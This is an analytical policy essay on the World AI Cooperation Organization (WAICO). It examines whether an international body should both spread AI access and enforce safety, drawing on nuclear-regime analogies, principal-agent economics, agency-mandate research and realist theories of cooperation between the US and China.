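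In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) also draws on the nuclear regime, proposing an international agency that would harmonise and monitor national rules. Belfield bases the scheme on control of computing power, which is easier to count and withhold than an algorithm.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, adds that sharing AI could attract countries far from the frontier and might also appeal to leading countries that want a larger share of the world market. This commercial motive makes the offer of access more believable but weakens the threat to withdraw it, since a government that wants to win customers for its companies will be reluctant to cut those customers off.

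Eight days after the signing ceremony, Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, published the most ambitious plan for WAICO. *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) argues for a much stronger organisation than the one the 29 states had just founded. The stronger organisation would set binding standards for high-risk AI, including rules on safety testing, and monitor members' compliance. Advanced members would pay into a technology transfer fund, and the organisation would run a shared pool of computing power. Members would first agree on a framework treaty and add stricter duties through later protocols.

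Huang describes benefits for members and safety standards, but nothing in the proposal makes the benefits conditional on following the standards. A member could therefore ignore the standards and still draw on the fund and the computing pool, unless the later protocols prevented it.

### Access that can be taken back

O'Keefe warned that shared benefits must be "robust to their defection", meaning that a recipient should not be able to break the agreement and keep the computing power or model weights. Some forms of access meet this test much better than others. A company that gives a foreign ministry online access to a model on its own servers can end that access in minutes. A chip supplier can stop shipments, but the chips it has already delivered will keep working. A model that anyone can download cannot be recalled. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) write in *Options and Motivations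 for International AI Benefit Sharing* that restricting some widely distributed AI capabilities becomes practically impossible.

A power reactor eventually needs new fuel, which gives its supplier continuing influence. Model weights do not run out, but they go out of date, so a country that broke the rules might keep its existing model but lose access to newer ones. That would be a serious penalty while AI is improving quickly, but it would not prevent harm that the old model could already cause.

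WAICO's founders have asked it to encourage an open-source ecosystem, which would promote the kind of access that is hardest to withdraw. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments, the economist Alicia García Herrero describes open models as central to China's strategy. Chinese companies release increasingly capable models that anyone can download, so they can win users in countries where price matters more than a slightly higher benchmark score.

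Free models also reduce what any organisation can demand in return for access. If the country in the example could already get 3 of its 4 units of access elsewhere, membership would add only 1, and joining would be worth 2 + 1 − 5 = −2. O'Keefe noted in 2024 that *Chips for Peace* might have to compete with Chinese technological aid that came with fewer conditions. If WAICO offers access without safety conditions, it will lack a bargain of its own and make it harder for others to strike one.

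The power to withdraw access has its own dangers. Dennis and colleagues point out that leading AI countries could break their promises after others had come to rely on their systems. A leading country could also threaten to cut off AI used by another country's hospitals unless that country's government changed an unrelated policy. Even sincere safety restrictions can preserve inequality, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. Recipients need some assurance that they will keep their access as long as they follow the rules.

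Probably the best reason to put safety duties and access in the same intergovernmental organisation is that its members can judge whether a recipient has broken the rules, as the IAEA's Board does for the projects it assists. In a deal between two governments, the supplier makes that judgment. A supplier in an organisation still controls the technology and might ignore the members' decision, but it would then be visibly breaking an agreement with all of them.

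As of December 2026, no intergovernmental AI organisation was known to have such a condition. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions none in its summary of WAICO's agreement. The UN, the ITU and the OECD do not make their help with AI depend on a country's safety record, and the network of safety institutes has no technology to offer. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, but under its own security policy and not to enforce safety rules that the buyers helped write.

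*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a milder penalty. An international mechanism would continuously assess countries' participation in AI governance and link the results to their reputations, partly to discourage them from leaving at will. Reputation matters to governments that want investment. But if reputation were the only thing at risk in the example, the damage would have to be worth more than 5 units, even if detection were certain.

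### Access as something owed

The fairness argument for sharing access to AI starts from the fact that AI affects many countries that had no part in developing it. According to Dennis and colleagues, automation could take away the advantage that poorer countries have in labour-intensive industries. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, the same countries would have the fewest resources to respond. A country that bears such risks and gets few of the benefits has grounds for complaint, whether or not it has signed a safety agreement.

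In their 2025 report, Dennis and colleagues estimated that moderate use of an advanced model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, roughly 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, and many models were free to download. But about a third of the world's population had no reliable internet connection, so cheaper models could help them only if someone also built the networks.

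China's government made access a central part of its thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. The plan asks leading AI countries to support developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and events that match buyers with suppliers. A separate point covers safety, including risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats. The plan does not make support for developing countries conditional on safety work.

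Support for wider access extends well beyond China. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, led by the United States, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. It called for closing the AI gap between countries and helping developing ones. China's resolution on building AI capacity followed in July, with American support. Both passed by consensus, so hardly any government was willing to oppose the principle in public. But the resolutions do not specify how much any country should give, and rich countries have a mixed record at best on earlier promises of access.

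Supporters of WAICO also argue that rules lack legitimacy if most countries had no part in writing them. Dennis and colleagues cite the UN's advisory body on AI, which counted the members of seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries, with about 9 percent of the world's population, belonged to all seven, while 118 countries belonged to none. At WAICO's launch, Guterres objected to AI being governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", Xinhua reported. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023.

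Governments in several regions have made similar arguments. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at WAICO's launch that it could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, argued at a July 2025 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries. The summit's statement on AI, which South Africa, Indonesia and India also supported, called for governance that meets the needs of the Global South. Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian political and security group, want international AI regulation to keep "a balance between development and security", according to a text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

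These statements show that the demand for a voice is widespread. They are weaker evidence that WAICO will satisfy it, since presidents tend to praise their host at a launch ceremony. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* calls for countries at different stages of development not just to attend but to help set the agenda, negotiate the rules and write the technical standards. A government with two diplomats and no AI specialists might have a vote in WAICO's Council and still struggle to help write those standards.

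How much legitimacy matters in practice depends on the danger. A rule about medical AI depends on health ministries in Kenya and Laos to apply it, and they are more likely to do so if they helped write it and it fits their hospitals. Preventing a loss of control at a frontier developer depends far more on the cooperation of the United States and China. An agreement between those two might reduce the danger for everyone, even if 118 countries had no part in it. Those countries could still fairly complain that two governments had decided how much risk they must live with.

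The fairness argument also makes the bargain harder to enforce. If poorer countries have a right to AI, an organisation that withdraws access may wrong them even when their governments have broken the rules, for example by hiding an unsafe data centre from inspectors. Withdrawal could harm people who had no part in that decision, such as patients in rural clinics.

An organisation could reduce this conflict by providing low-risk help without conditions and requiring safety guarantees only for the most capable models and large amounts of computing power. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting at once with low-risk help, such as digital infrastructure and narrow tools for healthcare or farming. The organisation would have less to withdraw under this approach, but it could still withdraw the models and computing power that matter most for severe risks.

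### When access counts as safety

The CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová interprets WAICO as treating safety as the spread of capabilities. Her interpretation is a serious objection to both arguments, because if giving a country AI counts as making AI safe, WAICO can report progress on safety every time it delivers a model and has no reason to withhold one. The initial projects she lists are training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI-powered weather warning system. The warning system could save lives in a cyclone, but it does not make AI safer.

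WAICO's supporters can reply that a country without AI expertise has to take a supplier's word for what a model does. Its officials cannot test whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in their own language, and they may not know what to ask for in a contract. They need computers, trained staff and access to models before they can find out. On this view, safety depends on spreading capability. The Chinese action plan gives this argument some support, because the help it lists for developing countries includes shared platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety evaluations.

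Blablová writes that WAICO could make AI safer around the world if it encouraged stricter testing. Studies have found some leading Chinese models more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. These models are spreading because they are cheap and their licences allow many uses. WAICO brings together the governments of China and many of the countries that use the models. An organisation would find it harder to influence the models if it didn't include China, and it would leave out many of their users if it didn't include the Global South.

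The reply is convincing for accidents in hospitals, schools and government offices, where a competent buyer can reject a bad product. It is less convincing for misuse, because a country's ability to test a model does not stop a criminal from downloading it.

Much therefore depends on what WAICO teaches and funds. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, China offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast summary from a Tsinghua University research centre. If a good share of those places train people to test models and investigate failures, WAICO's supporters will have some evidence for their reply. Courses that only teach officials to use Chinese software would support Blablová's reading.

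## The case for keeping safety apart from promotion

An organisation that spreads AI may neglect safety even if its members and staff sincerely want both. The argument runs as follows:

1. Promotion produces successes that people can see, such as a working cyclone warning system or a few thousand trained officials.
2. Successful safety work produces accidents and attacks that do not happen, and nobody can count those.
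3. Governments and donors reward what they can see.
4. Staff time is limited, so hours that go to one task are lost to the other.
5. Effort therefore moves from safety to promotion.

The case for separation doesn't depend on anyone being corrupt or careless. One weak point is the claim that safety work is invisible, since funders can count inspections and test reports, but those counts reveal little about the quality of the tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes the testing of AI models as an immature science, in which rewording a prompt can change the result and nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. A government funding this work therefore can't easily tell a careful test report from a careless one. Funders also become more willing to support prevention after a disaster, though that may not last.

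### What happens when only one task earns a reward

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who gives a worker several tasks and can measure some of them better than others. One of its examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to drill basic skills and spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching writing, which the tests don't measure.

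In the model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task. The employer cannot see effort, only a measure of it that contains random error, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate for measured performance. If the tasks are equally tiring, the worker moves effort to whichever task earns more pay, so the employer must pay the same rate for both to get effort on both. The employer cannot pay a rate for a task it cannot measure, so to get effort on that task it must also set the rate on the measured task to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured task is essential, even for a worker who does not mind risk. Their proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

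Suppose the staff of an AI organisation have ten units of effort to divide between placing AI systems in ministries and checking those systems for dangers. The organisation's members can measure the placement work but not the safety work. The staff care about both. The first unit of effort on either task is worth 10 points to them, the second 9, the third 8 and so on, so without any reward they split their effort evenly. The members then reward each unit of placement work with bigger budgets and better careers. If the reward is worth 4 points, a seventh unit of placement work is worth 4 + 4 = 8 points to the staff, while a fourth unit of safety work is worth only 7, so they spend seven units on placement and three on safety.

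In this example, the value to the members is the square root of the product of placement effort and safety effort. They therefore gain nothing from unchecked systems, or from checks when there are no systems to examine.

| Reward per unit of placement | Effort on placement | Effort on safety | Value to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
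| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The organisation's annual report would look better with every row because placements double, even though their value falls to zero. These staff resist putting all their effort into the measured task for a while. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest version, workers have no preference between the tasks, so they put all their effort into the measured one for even a tiny reward.

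More generally, the best reward for the measured task depends on *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂. *B*₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. *d* is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. In the example, *d* is 1 and *B*₁ equals *B*₂ at an even split, so the best reward is zero. But if promotion makes safety work easier, *d* is negative, and rewarding promotion improves safety too.

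When WAICO's supporters describe training as safety work, they imply that *d* is negative. That may be true of a course that teaches officials to test models, but it is probably not true of a specialist who has time by Friday either to find a hospital a supplier or to finish checking the last supplier's software, but not both.

The members could weaken the reward by paying the organisation a fixed amount however many projects it completes. WAICO's right to earn revenue from projects strengthens the reward instead. The members could also give the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two identical workers should give one the hardest tasks to measure and the other the easiest. The employer can then reward the second worker strongly without drawing effort away from the first worker's tasks. This works only if the tasks can be separated, which isn't possible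 on a production line, where the same person decides how fast and how carefully to work.

### From employees to public agencies

Governments can reward or punish their agencies without paying them a commission, by raising or cutting budgets, holding unpleasant hearings, and widening or narrowing an agency's powers. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, therefore applied the economists' model to US federal agencies. Biber predicts that an agency will do too little about goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with goals that are easier to measure. This can happen even if industry has not captured the agency and its staff want exactly what Congress wants, as long as Congress isn't sure that they do and so monitors and rewards them.

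Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which has to produce timber and protect wildlife. Timber sales are easier to count than rare animals, which often hide. As timber became more valuable, the service increasingly reopened areas it had closed to logging. In 1964 Congress took away its power to create or abolish wilderness areas.

But Congress had also pressed the service to sell more timber, as Biber acknowledges. An organisation that neglects safety may be doing what its member governments want, whatever is written in its treaty. In that case, a new safety body would achieve little, because the same governments would set its budget.

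The statistics on US agencies fit the theory fairly well. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) finds that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. Their staff are also less sure how their work connects to the agency's goals. Legislatures may give extra programmes to agencies whose jobs are already hard, which would explain part of the pattern. Biber's theory also assumes, for simplicity, that an agency has a single master. WAICO will have dozens, and some may want safety much more than others.

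The two parts of fairness, access and non-discrimination, also differ in how easy they are to measure. A secretariat can count the ministries that received a model, but nobody will know how many people the model wrongly denied a benefit unless someone investigates. The theory therefore predicts that an organisation like WAICO will do better at access than at safety or non-discrimination. Moving safety to another organisation would still leave non-discrimination with the one that promotes AI.

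### Staff, bad news and donors

Promotion might also win because the people who know a technology best have often made their careers in the industry that sells it. Biber attributes the Forest Service's devotion to timber partly to its staff's professional outlook, and cites surveys in which employees from more varied backgrounds were more likely to favour environmental protection. An AI secretariat would recruit many engineers who had spent years deploying AI, and they might see a delayed project as a failure. A safety-only body would have to hire from many of the same companies, but it would at least give its recruits a different job.

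Promoting AI also makes some safety findings embarrassing for the organisation that does it. If an organisation placed X-ray software in twenty hospitals and then discovered that the software missed tumours, a public warning would protect patients. But it would also reveal that the organisation had recommended a bad product, and it might put other ministries off AI altogether. Researchers cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* want third parties to test models because developers have an interest in not exposing the risks of their own products. An organisation that has placed a product shares some of that interest.

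An organisation may also need the goodwill of the states it judges. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reports that more than 75 percent of the World Health Organization's budget comes from voluntary contributions, which donors can withdraw at any time. Some observers believed that the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus pandemic an emergency because it feared upsetting China and losing Chinese money, though such a motive is difficult to prove. Curl advises that an AI organisation should be able to carry out its core functions even if it lost every voluntary contribution.

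Separating safety from promotion doesn't solve this last problem and could make it worse, because a safety-only body would mostly give its donors unwelcome findings.

### Remedies and their costs

According to Biber, economists and political scientists most often propose a separate organisation as the remedy. This ends the competition for staff time but creates a need for coordination. Biber points out that it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. Someone would have to settle their disputes, and that coordinator would face the same conflicting goals. In a bargain that exchanges access to AI for safety duties, a safety organisation that found a breach would have to persuade the access organisation to act on it.

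*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show that one organisation with competing missions can do better than two, because the tasks may need coordination. In the model, coordination matters most under the same conditions in which mixed goals do the most damage. The case for a split therefore depends on both how seriously safety and promotion conflict and how often the people doing one job need information or decisions from the people doing the other.

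Bodies with narrow mandates can also block one another's work. Biber describes the Port of Oakland in California, where several permitting agencies each had a single goal and a veto. Years of reviews and lawsuits failed to settle whether and how the port could dredge the bay to expand. A similar arrangement for AI might keep a good model out of hospitals for as long as a dangerous one.

A separate department with its own budget and head costs less than a separate organisation and keeps the specialists in one building. WAICO's Council could set one up as a subsidiary body, give it a fixed share of members' contributions, and give its head a fixed term and the right to publish without anyone's approval. But a later Council could reverse all of this.

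A safety department inside a promotional organisation would also be small compared with the other departments. Curl uses the budgets of twenty existing organisations to estimate that enforcing AI standards would cost $50 million to $500 million a year and sharing AI's benefits $1 billion to $10 billion. If one organisation did both, safety would account for between half a percent and a third of its spending. The head of safety might have little influence over colleagues with twenty times the budget. However, a levy of a few percent on a large access programme could pay for a respectable inspectorate.

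Outside review can be weak or strong. Wildlife agencies may comment on US dam licences, but Biber classes them as lobbyists because their comments have little legal force by themselves. The Endangered Species Act, by contrast, makes other agencies consult the Fish and Wildlife Service on whether their projects would drive a species to extinction, and private citizens can sue to enforce it. During lawsuits over the northern spotted owl in the late 1980s and early 1990s, the Forest Service asked for much more money for wildlife and recreation. Strong review also brings delay and litigation. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a citizen would struggle to sue WAICO. Outside reviewers such as national AI safety institutes would have to rely on publicity unless the members gave them the power to block projects.

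The easiest remedy to adopt is a legal rule that safety comes first. Under US law, the National Park Service must provide for visitors in ways that leave the parks "unimpaired" for future generations, but officials still have to decide how many cars and hotels that allows. Ranking goals also doesn't make safety easier to measure, so a secretariat under pressure could declare every project safe and claim to have obeyed the rule. Taken literally, the rule could stop all distribution of AI, because no system is free of risk. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that ranking goals can lead an agency to neglect the lower ones, which in an AI organisation could include access for poorer countries. A narrower rule, such as the entry test suggested earlier for WAICO's matching platform, would be easier for outsiders to check.

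### Proposals for safety-only AI institutions

Most proposals for safety-only institutions call for a separate organisation. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international AI safety agency that would copy the IAEA's controls but leave out its promotional work. The agency's tasks would include granting approvals. Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* describes a treaty organisation with the narrow aim of preventing global catastrophes. It would oversee the development of very advanced AI and respond to crises, and independent working groups would write its technical standards. Members would not have to share any resources. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* similarly cautions the UN against creating a broad AI agency without a specific mandate.

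Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go furthest. Their treaty would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and verify that it had stopped. In the 2025 version of the agreement, a technical body could make decisions quickly, but any member of an Executive Council could veto them. The organisation would not promote AI, but a powerful state could still block decisions it disliked.

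*International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would audit models, security and company management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. But an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. Other countries would then have to accept its results, even though a government institute would be judging its own country's most valuable companies.

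Several treaty proposals put safety first by limiting the computation that developers may use to train a model. Inspectors can check a numerical limit more easily than a judgement about acceptable risk. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would ban training runs that use 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations or more. Such limits need regular revision because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same computation.

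Some of these institutions would soon promote AI as well as oversee its safety. Bilge's treaty would also set up a joint international laboratory with a monopoly on building models above a lower threshold, and Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a multinational consortium with a similar monopoly. Developing the world's most capable AI is a form of promotion, and a new model would attract far more attention than a good inspection. Belfield accepts combining the two roles and would have the proposed monitoring agency also promote access to AI.

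### Who would join, pay and work there

A body that only restrains AI may attract few members, little money and no technical staff. In the earlier example of a bargain over access, a country that joined a safety-only agreement and complied ended up 3 units worse off than if it had stayed out.

The argument for separation assumes that funders reward only what they can see, but such funders would also underfund a separate safety body. In the table above, a reward of 6 points left safety with two of the ten units of effort. If the members then split the organisation and gave the new safety body enough money for only one unit, they would have less safety than before. Separation helps only if governments pay more for safety work when it stands alone. Curl suggests charging for audits, but 45 companies paying $200,000 each would raise $9 million a year, less than a fifth of the lowest estimate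 of the cost of enforcing standards. The fees would also make the inspectors financially dependent on the companies they inspect.

Staffing may be even harder. Ho and colleagues worried that an international AI safety project might draw scarce safety researchers away from frontier developers, where they could do more good, and that it would struggle to get access to the models it needed to study. An organisation that ran its own models and computers would have more to offer researchers.

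Countries sometimes accept restraint without being offered anything in return. Ho and colleagues note that many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force adopt its standards against money laundering because they see them as in their own interest. Tech Policy Press predicts that states will compromise more easily over catastrophic AI because the danger seems distant, but governments are also slow to pay for protection against distant dangers. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

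A safety agency can start work before every country joins. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, proposes starting with a coalition of committed states, scientists, civil society groups and companies. The network of AI safety institutes has begun in roughly this way. A coalition could train inspectors and agree on tests with few members, but the commentary calls the United States and China indispensable in the long run. Until both joined, the coalition would need permission from developers or their governments to examine most of the world's strongest models.

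## The case that the strongest states decide the outcome

Separating safety from promotion would make little difference if powerful states ignored the safety body. Realist scholars of international relations hold that an organisation does what its strongest members allow, whatever its mandate. They would expect both WAICO and a safety-only agency to fail when a safety measure would require a leading AI power to give up something it badly wants.

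### Organisations and the balance of power

*The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) applied realism to the period after the Cold War. Realism holds that no government stands above states, every state can hurt others, and none can be sure what the others intend. A state that wants to survive therefore seeks power and does not rely on promises. The most powerful states create international institutions and shape them to keep or increase their share of world power. Mearsheimer regarded NATO, for example, as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, and credited stability in Europe to the balance of power between the two sides.

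Such states limit their cooperation because they worry that others will cheat or gain more than they do. If sharing safety research improved American AI by 5 units and Chinese AI by 8, both countries would be better off, but an American government that feared Chinese power might refuse because its lead would shrink by 3.

Mearsheimer was explaining war and peace, where a state's survival can be at stake, unlike in setting a standard for runway lights. Frontier AI is closer to the military cases because armies can use it too.

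### Why high compliance can mislead

States keep most of their treaty commitments, usually without the threat of punishment. In the 1990s, the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes blamed most breaches on vague treaties, weak administrations and economic changes outside governments' control. They recommended consultation and technical help instead of sanctions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that governments may be choosing easy treaties. They imagined orchestras that cut their rehearsals by 75 percent and still play few wrong notes. A school board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

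Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if each country punishes a breach for two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. Even permanent punishment could sustain a cut of only about 37 percent.

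The evidence for this view comes partly from arms control. The first US–Soviet agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at the number each side already had or was building, so complying required little of either. In trade, enforcement grew stronger as commitments deepened. A country that lost a dispute could once block retaliation against it, but under the World Trade Organization retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects.

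The treaties that cut nuclear and conventional forces in Europe around the end of the Cold War are harder for the theory to explain, because they were deep and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that the cuts may not have been a real sacrifice, because Soviet politics had changed so much. They may be right, but nobody can observe what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaties, so a critic can call almost any successful treaty shallow after the fact.

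The argument does justify caution about WAICO. Its members' only clear duty is to pay their contributions, so even perfect compliance would be almost no evidence of safety.

Downs and colleagues also suggest that cooperation may be deeper in a small group whose members can all comply with demanding rules, but they leave open whether states must choose between deep cooperation and wide membership. If they must, giving many countries an equal voice will conflict with strict safety rules. WAICO, which sets no conditions for membership, would then do better on fairness than on safety.

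### When a promise holds

Suppose two AI powers promise to delay training their most capable models until they have agreed on safety tests. Each year, each state can keep the promise or break it. A state gets *R* in a year when both keep it, *T* when it alone breaks it, and *P* when both break it. Once either state breaks the promise, neither trusts the other again, and both get *P* in every later year.

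A state also puts a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, on next year's result compared with this year's. The two choices are worth:

- keeping the promise: *R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *w*)
- breaking it now: *T* + *wP* + *w*²*P* + … = *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*)

Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when *w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If breaking the promise brings a lead in AI that raises *T* to 11, the threshold rises to 8/10, or 0.8.

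| Weight on next year | Keep the promise | Break it when *T* = 5 | Break it when *T* = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 20 |

The weight a government gives to future benefits depends on its patience and on how likely it thinks the agreement is to last. A government might value next year's benefits at 95 percent of this year's but see a 20 percent chance that the agreement will have collapsed for other reasons by then. Its weight is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. It would keep its promise if it were sure the agreement would last, but would break it given this risk of collapse.

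Slow detection makes promises harder to keep. If a state can cheat for two years before the other notices, the thresholds rise from 0.5 to about 0.71 and from 0.8 to about 0.89. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) derives an equivalent condition with a separate term for the other side's delay in detecting and responding to a breach.

Fear of the technology can lower the threshold. If both governments believed that an unrestrained race might end in a loss of control, and so valued it at −5 instead of 1, the threshold with *T* = 11 would fall from 0.8 back to 0.5. A government that also feared its own models would value racing ahead alone less, which would lower the threshold further.

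All of this assumes that the injured state can still retaliate. Fearon notes that in a civil war, the faction that takes power can eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently, so the threat of later retaliation does not restrain it. A government that expected a short lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would discount its rival's threats for the same reason, and might break its promise even if that expectation was wrong.

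In this calculation, two powerful states can sustain a promise by threatening each other, and no organisation plays a part. If the threats are too weak, a better-worded mandate for an organisation will not strengthen them.

### Bargaining over the terms

States have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it. In Fearon's model, the more powerful state is the one that loses less if there is no deal. If *T* = 5 and an agreement gives one state 4 and the other 2, instead of 3 each, the disadvantaged state's threshold rises from 0.5 to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, so it is more likely to break the agreement. But if that state is weak and would get −1 rather than 1 without a deal, its threshold is only (5 − 2)/(5 + 1) = 0.5. Weak states therefore accept terms that strong ones would reject, so lasting agreements tend to favour the strong.

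When states care more about the future, an agreement is easier to enforce, but each side is also more willing to hold out for better terms, because those terms will last. In Fearon's model, two states prefer different deals, and each waits for the other to give in. If they don't settle at once, the expected delay is *D*/(*r* × (1 + *C* − *D*)). Cooperation is worth a total of 1 a year, *D* is the yearly difference between the better and the worse deal, *C* is the two states' combined yearly loss while they have no agreement, and *r* is the rate at which they discount the future. With *D* = 0.4 and *C* = 1, the expected delay is two and a half years at a discount rate of 10 percent and five years at 5 percent.

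Fearon uses this to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union spent so long in a costly arms race. The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to wait, writing in June 1955 that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". Serious bargaining came in the 1960s, on matters where each side could check the other: atmospheric nuclear tests, which were easy to detect, and later missiles that satellites could photograph.

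American and Chinese leaders may each see a reason to delay an agreement on AI. The United States has the stronger companies. But according to Cronin and Lai's *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that China's lag in frontier models had fallen from about nine months to four or five in little more than a year. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably expect better terms later, while an American one might hope that export controls would widen the gap again.

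### Competing readings of WAICO

Cronin and Lai of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, place WAICO at the centre of a Chinese effort to export a complete AI system, from chips and cloud services to standards and training. A country that ran its payments and digital identity on such a system would find it expensive to leave, and China would gain political leverage. They point to Indonesia, which joined WAICO and already depends heavily on Huawei for its 5G networks.

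This argument is stronger on Chinese companies than on WAICO, which had no known programmes of its own when they wrote in July 2026. Their remedy is for the United States to offer trusted partners everything from chips to regulatory advice through an initiative called AI Spark, so that those countries can develop their own capabilities. But a country that relied on American suppliers for all of this could find them just as hard to leave as Chinese ones. The news site Semafor reported that sudden US export controls on two Anthropic models in the summer of 2026 disrupted foreign companies and governments that used them.

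Thome (2026) describes WAICO as part of Beijing's growing confidence in proposing a non-Western global order, in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, another Washington organisation that follows China. Thome is more cautious about WAICO's effects, because so little is known about how it will work.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) treats WAICO as an attempt to write the rules, one that could succeed because Chinese models are popular. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times. But Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba and two other companies whether to bar foreigners from downloading their model weights. A ban would contradict WAICO's function of encouraging open source. If Beijing imposed one and the other members could do nothing about it, that would be good evidence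 for the realist view.

Earlier Chinese diplomacy also gives reason to doubt that WAICO will set the world's rules. Basu points out that a decade of Chinese and Russian effort on internet governance did not win developing countries over to a fully state-controlled model. Basu expected them to be similarly selective on AI. The 38 signatures since then show wide interest in WAICO, but the agreement imposes so few duties that signing it is weak evidence that a government shares China's aims.

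China and some of its partners describe WAICO as a remedy for exclusion. At its launch, Xi promised to help poorer countries and to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI", Chatham House reports.

These readings can all be true, since offering excluded countries something they want is a good way to gain influence over them. The amount of influence depends on what alternatives those countries have. Chinese companies built the national fibre network of Tanzania, a WAICO signatory, with Chinese state loans. But Nkundwe Mwasaga, the head of the country's technology commission, told Semafor that "America leads the pack". Mwasaga is developing a national AI model that local companies can build on with either Chinese or American technology.

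WAICO's conduct will be better evidence than speeches. If its matching platform offers hospitals American, Indian and European products alongside Chinese ones, the fear of a trap will look exaggerated. The voting rules also allow the Council to adopt a decision that China opposes. If it did so and China complied, that would count against the realists.

### The American position and the talks with China

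A US State Department spokesperson told Semafor in July 2026 that China's AI diplomacy begins with promises of partnership and leads to "dependency on Chinese infrastructure" and poor technical standards. According to Basu, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said at the New Delhi AI summit in February that the United States wanted the world to use American AI "from the bottom up". The Trump administration prefers, however, to share it with governments it trusts. At the start of the year, the United States left several international bodies, including one that helps countries improve their cybersecurity.

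By autumn the US was nevertheless negotiating directly with China. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks mentioned this, as Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

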